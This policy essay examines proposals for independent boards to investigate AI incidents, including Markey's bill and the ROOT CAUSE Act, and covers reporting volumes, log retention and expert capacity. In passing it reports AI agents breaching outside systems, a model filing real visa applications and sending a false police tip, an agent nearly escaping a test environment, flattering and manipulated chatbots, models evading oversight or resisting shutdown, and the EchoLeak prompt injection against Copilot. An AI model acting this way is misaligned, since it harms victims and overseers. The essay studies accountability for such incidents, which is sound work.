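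Of the three kinds of oversight Shneiderman proposed, only retrospective analysis is a safety investigation board's job. The other two belong to a regulator, and combining them with investigation would bring back the conflict of interest that Congress removed in 1974. If the board had approved a hospital's diagnostic software and the software then missed cancers, the board would have to investigate its own approval. In his slides, Shneiderman also raised the question of whether the board should have the power to enforce its recommendations, which the NTSB doesn't have. Companies would find it harder to ignore a board that could order changes, but they would also have more reason to be guarded with it.

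He did not expect the board to replace lawsuits. In the Science Friday interview *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable*, he said that lawyer friends thought existing liability law was probably good enough, and that he wanted independent reviews of disasters that everyone could read. In his slides, he opposed "hold harmless" contracts, which free a software maker from responsibility for its product's failures.

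Shneiderman also saw that such a board would need records, and told a workshop panel that he wanted "a flight data recorder for every algorithm", according to GeekWire. This may be the most durable part of his proposal. The NTSB could not recover the cab video that Norfolk Southern had overwritten, and an investigator of an AI system would have the same problem if the developer had not kept the system's inputs and actions. At the same panel, he accepted that the board might not work exactly like the NTSB and could instead be a "SWAT team" of people who understand algorithms.

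### A reporting system with an investigator attached

In March 2024, Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked how anyone would learn of AI incidents. Their paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), found only two organisations actively trying to collect all kinds of AI incidents, and both relied on the public to submit press reports. One, the AI Incident Database, had 2,813 reports of 547 incidents in September 2023. The other had more than 1,100 entries. The two classified harm differently, so researchers could not easily combine or compare their data.

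Dixon and Frase proposed three ways to collect incident reports. Companies would have to report certain incidents to an outside body, usually a government agency. People and organisations without that duty could report voluntarily. Journalists, watchdogs and the public would have their own channel. The proposal drew partly on health care, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. A federal framework would set minimum requirements, which agencies could adapt to their own fields.

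Under one proposal, an independent agency would investigate significant incidents to find the root cause and recommend improvements. Incident reports would help the agency choose its cases, which the Chemical Safety Board had to do for decades without a reporting rule. With a steady supply of reports, an AI agency could see, for instance, that the same kind of chatbot failure had occurred at ten companies, and investigate one case thoroughly.

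Dixon and Frase's paper describes reporting in much more detail than the agency. They defined an AI incident broadly, as an event in which someone suffers tangible or intangible harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Examples include biased hiring decisions and the bad advice that the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot reportedly gave people seeking help. The definition requires harm, so it excludes near misses. They left the choice of reportable incidents to later work, and that choice would largely determine the agency's workload.

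*Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) proposes a narrower body, an AI Security Review Board that would start with cyberattacks and try to establish what part AI had played in them. It would have subpoena power, its own budget and full-time members from government, the technology industry and civil society. These features would fix several faults of the earlier cyber board, whose members were part-time volunteers.

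Egan and Nie were writing after Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic could see the attack because the hackers were using its service. If the hackers had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no developer would have been watching. Egan and Nie therefore wanted investigators who could work backwards from the victims. They cited the failure of Australia's first online census in 2016, when people suspected a foreign government until investigators found, after months of work, that the system was badly prepared and the attack was amateur.

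A subpoena would work on an American victim or developer, but not on an anonymous hacker or a Chinese company that published its model a year earlier. Still, an investigator with the victim's logs may be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent was typing the commands, which the government can't reliably find out now.

### Markey's bill

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026, after AI agents broke into several organisations' systems that summer. Markey argued that the public was learning critical details "piecemeal" and could not depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

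The design closely follows the NTSB. The president would appoint five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital evidence specialists. It would work separately from regulators and "without assigning legal fault or liability". ExecutiveGov reported that the board would have to publish its findings and recommendations.

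Besides the company whose model caused an incident, the board could examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in the government's own oversight. The earlier cyber board never reviewed SolarWinds, a case that would have been awkward for its parent department. A board with confirmed members and its own mandate could take such a case more easily. However, the bill would have it coordinate with the commerce secretary, and its freedom to take such cases would depend largely on how that coordination worked in practice.

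The board could also investigate near misses, such as a "narrowly averted" hack by an AI agent. It would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting events that could have disrupted important communications or commerce, or exposed sensitive information. An engineer could use it to describe an agent that almost escaped a test environment. But a company could choose not to report a near miss, and the board would then have to learn of it from someone else.

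The bill is less clear about which victims it covers. Johnson describes the board as covering hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov describes it as also covering other systems, "particularly" those supporting critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the best-known AI incident of 2026 might fall outside the board's authority under Johnson's narrower description. Transocean spent years contesting the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas over a similar question about that board's authority.

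A case that became public that same week is harder still because it crosses borders. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. An American board could question OpenAI, an American company, but the victim is a foreign government. Aviation handles such cases through accredited representatives from each state involved, but nothing in the published accounts of Markey's bill suggests an equivalent.

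Since *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the board's members at will despite their fixed terms. Markey has chosen strong powers for the board over job security for its members, which seems the better choice for AI because a few companies hold nearly all the evidence.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act

On 18 November 2026, Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would examine major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, find their root causes and recommend changes. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

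The board could begin an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for it, and it would publish its criteria for choosing cases, ExecutiveGov reported. This improves on the 2022 cyber board, where officials chose the cases. Published criteria would also let outsiders ask why the board had passed over an incident that met them. But the majority could decline a case that embarrassed the government or an important company, whereas the NTSB must investigate civil air crashes.

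Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ExecutiveGov mentions subpoenas. Infosecurity Magazine refers to rules on "access to information", which could equally include a power to compel evidence or cover only the handling of what companies volunteer. If the board has no subpoena power, it will depend on cooperation, as its predecessor did.

The two accounts also differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine says the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, which is the usual limit on a safety board. ExecutiveGov says nobody would face liability based on the findings. That would be a much larger protection, closer to the rule that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits. It might even be wider than that rule, which doesn't cover prosecutions. A company's lawyers would want to know which account is correct before letting an engineer speak freely.

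Putting the board inside CISA saves time and money, because the agency already has offices, security clearances and people who know the victims. But it would bring back the weak separation from CISA that made companies wary of the old board. CISA is also short of staff. Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, have left or been sidelined since January 2025, according to House Democrats' figures in MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. Unless Congress gives the new board its own staff, the board will have to borrow them from CISA.

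The bill has some political advantages over Markey's. It has sponsors from both parties, and the Republicans who run the House Homeland Security Committee released it as part of a package. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, presented the package as support for the administration's work on AI security. The bill also includes rules on conflicts of interest, which Garbarino had worried about with the old board.

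### A duty to investigate, and a confidential exchange

Lawmakers can require independent investigations without first creating a board. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief recommends changing the reporting rules of American states and the European Union to require an independent investigation after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Under such a rule, OpenAI would not have been able to choose whether to admit investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, though it might still have disputed whether the incident was serious enough.

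GovAI also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data for investigators. The brief asks for more reliable attribution of agents, which means tracing an online action to the AI agent behind it. OpenAI took about two months to learn of the breach in Australia, and better attribution might have shortened that. After an investigation, the developer would have to make a plan to fix the failure, someone would check the fix, and other developers would be told the lessons. Requiring a fix goes further than an NTSB recommendation, which the FAA can reject.

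If developers chose and paid the investigators, they would have a commercial reason to be lenient, as evaluators who hope to be invited back do now. A public agency could choose the investigators instead, or charge developers a fee and appoint investigators from an approved list. Either arrangement would be quicker to set up than a full board, but the investigators would need their own legal powers to obtain records that a developer withheld.

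The AI industry has drafted a different kind of scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It would be a confidential reporting system modelled on the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of mistakes and close calls, and its staff remove the names, look for patterns and publish the accounts. NASA can't punish anybody. The FAA can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes.

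An AI exchange could be valuable for the same reasons. Developers probably see many failures that harm nobody, and a competitor could avoid repeating one if it knew about it. But the FAA's waiver gives pilots a practical reason to report, and an industry scheme can't offer similar protection, because only legislators or regulators can grant immunity from regulatory action or lawsuits. Confidentiality also makes the exchange a poor substitute for investigating a serious incident, since the public would have no more evidence than it has today. Aviation has both NASA's system to collect confidential reports and the NTSB to investigate accidents.

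### The proposals compared

The table compares these six proposals. A dash marks a point that the published summaries of a proposal do not settle.

| | Shneiderman's board | CSET researchers' agency | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | GovAI's recommendations | Shared AI Findings Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal mandate | Federal reporting framework | Statute | Statute | Changes to state and EU reporting rules | Industry draft |
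| Trigger | Failure of a high-stakes algorithm, plus earlier review and monitoring | Significant AI incident | Major cyber incident or near miss | Major cyber incident, if a majority votes to investigate | Sufficiently serious incident or near miss | A confidential report |
| Membership | Independent safety experts | Independent board | Five members confirmed by the Senate, at most three from one party | Set by the bill, with rules on conflicts of interest | Independent investigators | – |
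| Powers | Subpoenas, perhaps enforceable recommendations | – | Subpoenas | Some access to information, no enforcement, subpoenas unconfirmed | Required data preservation and checks on fixes | No legal powers |
| Company participation | – | Mandatory and voluntary reports | Subpoenaed evidence and voluntary near-miss reports | – | Mandatory reports and plans for fixes | Sharing of findings |
| Use in court | Existing liability law continues | – | Board assigns no fault, admissibility unclear | Accounts differ | Trial of legal protection for early, candid reports | – |
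| Publication | Public reviews | Lessons for developers, policymakers and the public | Public findings and recommendations | Published criteria for choosing cases | Lessons shared across the industry | Confidential |

Markey's bill has the fullest set of powers and is the only one of the six that clearly combines subpoenas with a duty to publish and a ban on assigning fault. None of the summaries describes anything like the NTSB's party system. A board could learn a lot from a developer's engineers, but Congress would have to decide whether the engineers should help gather evidence or only answer questions about it.

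The other large gap is whether courts could use the reports. A ban on assigning fault would not by itself keep a report out of a lawsuit, just as it does not in England. If Congress does not settle this, the first company to face both an investigation and a damages claim will probably ask a court to do so.

### Harms outside the bills

Shneiderman worried about algorithms that deprived people of a job or a loan, or led to false accusations. He returned to this concern in a later essay, which Maryland Today summarises in *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety*. Dixon and Frase's proposal would also cover these harms, but both bills would leave out most such cases.

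If a hiring system unfairly rejected older applicants, there would be no cyber incident to investigate, because nobody would have broken into a computer system. The same is true of the eating disorder chatbot, or of a companion app that encouraged a teenager's delusions. Some misbehaviour by AI agents would probably fall outside the bills too. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police without hacking the department. Another model filed incomplete visa applications, which come closer because they reached a federal website, but it would be a stretch to call them a major cyber incident.

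GovAI's scheme is wider in that it covers what a model does during training and inside the company, so a model that deceived its developer could qualify even if no outside system was involved. However, it concerns the most capable models, so it would often miss the much simpler software that ranks job applicants or welfare claims. The industry exchange would probably also focus on large developers, and its confidential reports would do little for someone who had lost a job.

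Sen. Markey's office lists bias, children's safety and automated management of workers in a separate "AI Accountability Agenda". Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act in December 2025. The bill would bar companies from using discriminatory algorithms in important decisions and require testing before and after a system goes into use (Rep. Jayapal's office, *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025).

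One reasonable argument for this division is that discrimination in hiring and lending is already unlawful, and victims may gain more from an agency that can stop it than from a board that can only explain it. Discrimination also tends to appear as a pattern across thousands of decisions, with no single event to trigger an investigation. But a board could be given a different trigger, so this is not a good reason to exclude the subject. England's health investigators choose recurring problems and study them across many hospitals, and a board could examine screening software in the same way.

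A narrow start is also more practical, because a new board with fifty investigators could not cover cyberattacks, hiring, chatbots and medical software well. Hacking leaves logs and usually has an identifiable victim, so early investigations would have a fair chance of finding out what happened. However, Congress might then consider the problem solved, and people harmed by chatbots would still have to rely on lawsuits.

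### Existing agencies, Congress or the states

The main alternative is to give the work to existing bodies. Shneiderman raised this himself in the later essay, asking whether the Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Communications Commission could oversee the algorithms in their fields. He also asked whether accounting firms could audit algorithms and whether insurers could push developers towards safer designs, as they do in construction.

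An existing agency knows its field and can order a remedy. It can also be quicker, as NHTSA was in the Waymo case. A new board would also take years to hire people and write procedures. Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, made a similar objection to a "cyber NTSB" in 2021. She thought the timelines alone would make one "almost impossible" and that the government should first settle who does what after a cyber incident, according to R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*

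Several bills take this route. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House, would make developers of the most capable models report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. Reportable events include models trying to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Companies would therefore have to report some failures that hurt nobody, which California's law mostly doesn't require.

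Another bill, H.R. 9333, would create a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory. It has passed in committee, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. A bill from Sen. Warner's office (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST within 90 days of becoming law. The heads of NIST, the Commerce Department and CISA would each choose members. The board would deal with testing models before release, so it is closer to Shneiderman's planning oversight than to the NTSB.

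The AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest. Moran introduced it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and allow the department to order them to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

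These agencies could stop a dangerous system, which a safety board can't, but it is less certain how much they would help explain what went wrong. An official who receives a seven-day report learns that something happened, but usually has only the company's first guess at the cause. Engineers also have more to fear from a department that can fine their employer $20 million a day than from a safety board. If the department's own rules had been too weak, it would be investigating itself. A sensible arrangement could have companies report to the Commerce Department and an independent board investigate the few incidents that matter most.

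Congress could also investigate directly. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argued that the government must evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. Committees already have subpoena power and don't need a new law to start. They have sometimes obtained evidence that a safety board could not, as when Senator Grassley's subcommittee obtained the study of overheated fuel tanks.

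Congressional committees are less suited to regular investigations. Their priorities change with each election, they have few engineers, and members can use hearings to attack or defend a company. No rule limits their inquiries to preventing future incidents, so witnesses are likely to give carefully prepared answers. After an incident, Congress is better placed to decide what the law should require than to work out why a model behaved as it did.

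States could act sooner than the federal government. California already receives incident reports, and the companies most likely to have a serious incident are based there. It could give a state body the power to investigate them, perhaps with help from universities. That body would have more trouble than a federal one getting evidence from other states, and it would have no authority over federal agencies. Dixon and Frase also warned that separate state schemes would probably produce uneven data, because each state would define and record incidents in its own way.

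A federal law could also stop the states from trying. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would have barred them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include incident reporting and outside audits. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a revised version that would preserve state laws offering more protection. Under that version, states could keep experimenting, and a federal board could later copy what worked.

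### The new Congress

Neither board bill has become law. As of 3 December 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page listed no committee vote on the ROOT CAUSE Act. That day the cybersecurity subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, announced a hearing on AI threats, encryption risks and major computer failures, which would give members a chance to discuss the bill. Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. There is no comparable effort to pass the two board bills, and Congress must also settle government funding, which runs out on 11 December.

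Bills that have not passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them and restart the committee process. Democrats will control the House in the new Congress, which begins that day, and Lieu will be their fourth-ranking leader.

Bennie Thompson of Mississippi will probably chair the committee that handles CISA. He wants it to spend considerable resources on the government's response to cyber emergencies after November's outages, according to Bazail-Eimil and Miller in *Bennie Thompson has big plans to clean up DHS in 2027*. He complained that members had received no briefings on the outages, classified or otherwise. He therefore has reasons to want an investigator, but may be wary of one that answers to DHS, which he accuses of keeping Congress uninformed.

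This could help a board as independent as Markey's, but the bill creating it would still have to pass the Senate. It would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. A board inside CISA would be easier for the administration to accept, and House Democrats could use their majority to ask for subpoena power and a separate staff in return.

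## Does the accident board model fit AI used by millions?

The two board bills in Congress deal mainly with hacks, which, like accidents, have a victim and a date. Most people encounter AI in more ordinary ways, through a chatbot or software that sorts their job application. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*. Accident boards developed in aviation, where crashes are rare and hard to hide, and the same aircraft types fly for decades. AI lacks some of these advantages but has a few that aviation never had.

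### The number of cases

The NTSB completed 1,436 investigation reports in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Board members voted on 18 of them, and staff approved the rest. The agency still could not investigate everything it was supposed to. Its list of uninvestigated railway accidents runs for pages, and the reason given is nearly always "limited resources".

Suppose people have a billion exchanges with AI systems every day and one in a million goes seriously wrong. That would be 1,000 serious failures a day, or 365,000 a year, about 250 times the number of reports the NTSB completed in 2025. A billion exchanges is a cautious figure, because ChatGPT's users were already sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025. The failure rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At one serious failure per billion exchanges, there would be one case a day,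 which an agency the size of the NTSB could handle.

OpenAI has published some rates, though not of failures. It estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At today's 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million people a week. Many of them were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and the model may have answered well.

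To count the failures, someone would have to judge the answers. OpenAI has trouble even finding the relevant conversations, because they are so rare that any useful search also flags harmless ones. When clinicians rated the model's answers, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. To decide whether an injury counts as serious, an air accident investigator can check for a broken bone. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar problem in testing, where people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

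Many AI failures also go unreported. The FAA hears about an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine American industries. By contrast, the government typically learns about AI failures from the media, a supporter of a federal AI database said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product or service told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a public body. The user of a faulty chatbot would probably complain to the company that runs it, if to anyone. A United Nations scientific panel, cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), has noted that no single organisation or country sees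 enough incidents to identify every pattern.

#### Thresholds, samples and classes

The simplest way to reduce the number of cases is to set a severity threshold. CSET proposes a board that would investigate only "significant" incidents and leave the rest to a reporting system. If one in a thousand of the failures in the illustration were significant, the board would be back to one case a day.

Companies have an incentive to argue about where such a threshold falls. Wei and Heim describe how, when the rules on reporting safety defects were vague, some car manufacturers denied that a defect was related to safety. One later recalled its cars for that defect. A high threshold also excludes most near misses. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A board that looked only at the worst cases would miss many chances to learn from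 less harmful ones, though voluntary reports could recover some of them.

A board could learn about common failures by investigating a random sample of cases. If it investigated 400 of the year's 365,000 cases, a fault behind 5% of all cases would turn up about 20 times. A fault behind one case in 10,000 would have only a 4% chance of appearing in the sample, even though it had harmed 36 people that year. The board would also need a list of cases to sample from, and at present only the developer could compile one.

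The most promising remedy is to treat a whole class of failures as one case. Everyone who uses a chatbot may be using the same model, so a thousand failures can have a single cause. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering. In May 2025 somebody changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began to raise claims of a genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give both examples in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* and observe that one design problem can be responsible for "entire classes of incidents". An investigator could have explained all of Grok's failures much faster by examining the changed instructions than by reading its conversations one at a time.

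In computer security, a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures gives each known software flaw one number, no matter how many computers have it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an AI incident hub based partly on that list.

Nobody knows which cases share a cause until someone has investigated a few. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle that caused similar injuries. Unexpected braking triggered one crash, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A database could easily group them together. A board could start with cases that look alike and separate them as evidence came in, much as the NTSB has had to do with Waymo's school bus incidents.

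An AI board therefore could not be required to investigate every serious failure, as the NTSB is in aviation, because there would be too many cases. It could still choose which ones to investigate, as the NTSB does with road crashes.

### Harm without a place or time

Some AI failures are as easy to locate as a crash. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live government website after its practice form failed to load. An investigator could follow the log from that moment.

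Bias in hiring software doesn't produce a distinct accident for a board to investigate. If a program recommends 30% of younger applicants for an interview but only 27% of equally qualified older ones, about 30 of every 1,000 older applicants lose an interview because of the bias, and nobody can tell which 30. Each rejection may look reasonable by itself, so nothing prompts anyone to call an investigator.

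A board could still study the pattern, as England's health investigators do with recurring problems in hospitals. The NTSB does some of this work too, but in 2025 it completed only one research product, compared with 1,436 accident reports. Investigating the hiring program would mean collecting the ages, qualifications and results of thousands of applicants from many employers. That would require statisticians rather than a go team, since there would be no accident site to visit.

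Most of the incident reporting systems that Wei and Heim examined don't cover both safety and rights violations. Wei and Heim suggest this may be partly historical, since people, not machines, used to cause most rights violations. The EU's AI Act includes both in its definition of a serious incident, so a board that investigates both is at least legally conceivable.

Long conversations with a chatbot fall somewhere between the visa form and the hiring program. If someone talks to a chatbot for months while their beliefs grow stranger, the transcript records when each message was sent, but perhaps no single message did the damage. The person's health, family and work also belong in the explanation. Air accident investigators routinely deal with several causes and can often simulate what would have happened without one of them, but nobody can simulate how a person's year would have gone without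 the chatbot.

### Evidence that can be copied

An investigator who has an exact copy of an AI model can feed it the same inputs, change one thing and see whether the failure disappears. In principle, this gives AI investigators a better tool than any aviation investigator has, because aviation investigators cannot rerun a crash.

Ezell and colleagues set out what investigators would need in order to do this with AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using other software. They sort possible causes into three groups:

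- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request or a malicious web page.
- Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in the agent's work, such as overlooking an important instruction. The term does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

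To tell these apart, investigators need a log of all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including any reasoning the model wrote down. They also need the exact version of the model, a record of recent changes to it, the settings that control how random its answers are, and information about the tools the agent used. If an agent bought the wrong thing online, for example, investigators would want to see what was in the shopping cart before and after.

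Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could send a user an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private information without the user clicking on anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the software around the model had stopped neither the malicious email nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These explanations call for different remedies, and an investigator would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to determine which explanation is correct.

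A model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer, so investigators shouldn't treat it as proof of what went wrong. Rerunning a conversation is also imperfect evidence, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Investigators would start from the exact conversation that went wrong, and they could report how often the failure recurred. The chance of failure could be far higher there than in random exchanges, where a failure that occurs once in a million would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 1,000.

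Developers also withdraw old models. A rule could require them to keep a copy of every version they release, which would cost little compared with training a model. Reconstructing an agent's surroundings is harder, because the websites it visited will have changed and some of the necessary details may exist only on the user's computer.

The most serious obstacle is privacy. Transcripts can contain people's medical worries, business plans and passwords, so there are good reasons to delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept prompts and replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have their data deleted immediately. In one test, Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had done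 the same and detection had taken as long, the default 30-day period would have ended before Anthropic noticed.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. Companies could keep logs longer when an agent handles something risky, such as a user's money, and could be stricter about which customers get immediate deletion. This seems a fair compromise, although a large store of private conversations is a target for thieves. Aviation has not fully solved the problem of retaining records either. The Alaska Airlines jet that lost its door plug landed safely with its voice recorder intact, but the device had recorded over the crucial minutes before anyone saved them.

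### Findings that arrive late

A major NTSB investigation normally takes 12 to 24 months, and the one into the door plug took 17. OpenAI's models change much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the standard model for free ChatGPT users, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. By the end of September it had released GPT-6.1 Sol, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. A board that began investigating the August model the week it became standard, and worked at the NTSB's usual speed, would publish its report in August 2027 at the earliest.

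The company may also have fixed the problem long before a board publishes its report. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% compared with its August version. The two versions were less than three months apart, far less time than the NTSB normally takes to complete a major report.

But boards can issue recommendations before the final report. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations five weeks after the Washington collision, and issued a total of 14 urgent recommendations in 2025. An AI board could do the same as soon as it found a danger that other developers might share. It would have to act quickly, because five weeks is a large part of the interval between those two releases.

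How long a finding stays useful depends on what it is about. An explanation of one model's strange answer may be obsolete in weeks. A finding about training lasts longer, because developers tend to use similar methods on the next model. For example, users may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, and a developer that trains on that feedback can produce another model that flatters its users. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had caused harm in combination. Any developer that tests changes one at a time could repeat that mistake. Findings about management probably last longest. The Tempe report's criticism of Uber's supervision, for instance, was still useful after the software was no longer in use.

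An investigator also has an advantage over someone testing a new model before release, because the version that failed stays the same as long as somebody keeps a copy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls pre-release testing "a moving target" because of rapid progress. Once a board has built a test that reproduces the failure, it can run the test on each new model to see whether the old finding still holds.

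### Someone who can act

The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations, and the recipients did what it asked in 82% of cases. Many of these went to regulators that could order a change. The FAA, for example, certifies aircraft designs and can ground a whole fleet. Regulators in other countries usually learn of a defect quickly because their countries are parties to the Chicago Convention.

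No American agency certifies AI models, and no treaty on AI resembles the Chicago Convention. The EU has come closest to assigning responsibility, but its rules have gaps. Its AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require them to report what they find. The Act also set up a panel of independent scientists who can raise concerns about powerful models, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel cannot itself demand access or make anyone act on its findings.

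A regulator matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can correct every copy at once, faster than any airline could modify its aircraft. OpenAI, for example, could have followed a recommendation about GPT-4o overnight.

Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the model itself for anyone to download and can't recall it afterwards. A board could ask the developer to change its next release, or ask the websites that host the model to add a warning, but neither would affect the copies already in use. The cyber board faced the same problem with Log4j and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade.

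Other failures arise from how a customer, such as a hospital or bank, has set up a developer's model, and there may be thousands of such customers. Wei and Heim compare this to pesticides, which harm people at many points between manufacture and consumption. In the United States, tracking those harms involves farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, most state governments and several federal agencies. A board with a finding about chatbots in medicine might similarly have to address the developer, the hospitals and the health regulator, and each could wait for the others to act.

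One option is to let the investigators order changes themselves. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency, which would help revise their security and safety procedures. This would save time, but the agency would then have to investigate its own work. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Congress would do better to give a regulator the power to order changes and let the board recommend them.

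Utah offers a smaller example of how to get companies to cooperate. The state exempts some AI companies from certain rules while they try out products under supervision. Michelle Sipics, a fellow of the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, has proposed that these companies pledge to publish the findings of any investigations, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. They would plausibly agree because they want the exemption.

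### Experts, and what they may publish

An accident board needs people who understand the technology and do not work for the company under investigation. AI has some such people, but not many. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and publishes results and software tools. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that developers can decline to give the institute a model before release, and that nobody is required to tell Parliament when they do. A statute could secure access to models, but recruiting experts is harder. The NTSB already lists "limited specialized AI talent" among the obstacles to using AI in its own work.

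The most important skills for investigating AI incidents may not be specific to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends CAST, a method that maps who or what was supposed to control each part of a system and looks for where that control failed. Researchers have applied it to the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. An investigator trained in CAST would not need to understand every detail of a model's training to examine how its developer approved it.

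A board would need the developer's own engineers for those details. The NTSB's party system would work less well here, because it relies partly on rival parties watching one another. After a chatbot fails, the developer may be the only party that knows how the model was trained. A competitor's engineers could catch an evasive answer, but no developer would want them to read its training records. Academics and evaluators such as METR could provide some of the missing expertise and scrutiny. AI tools could also help, though the investigators at OpenAI found that these need careful checking.

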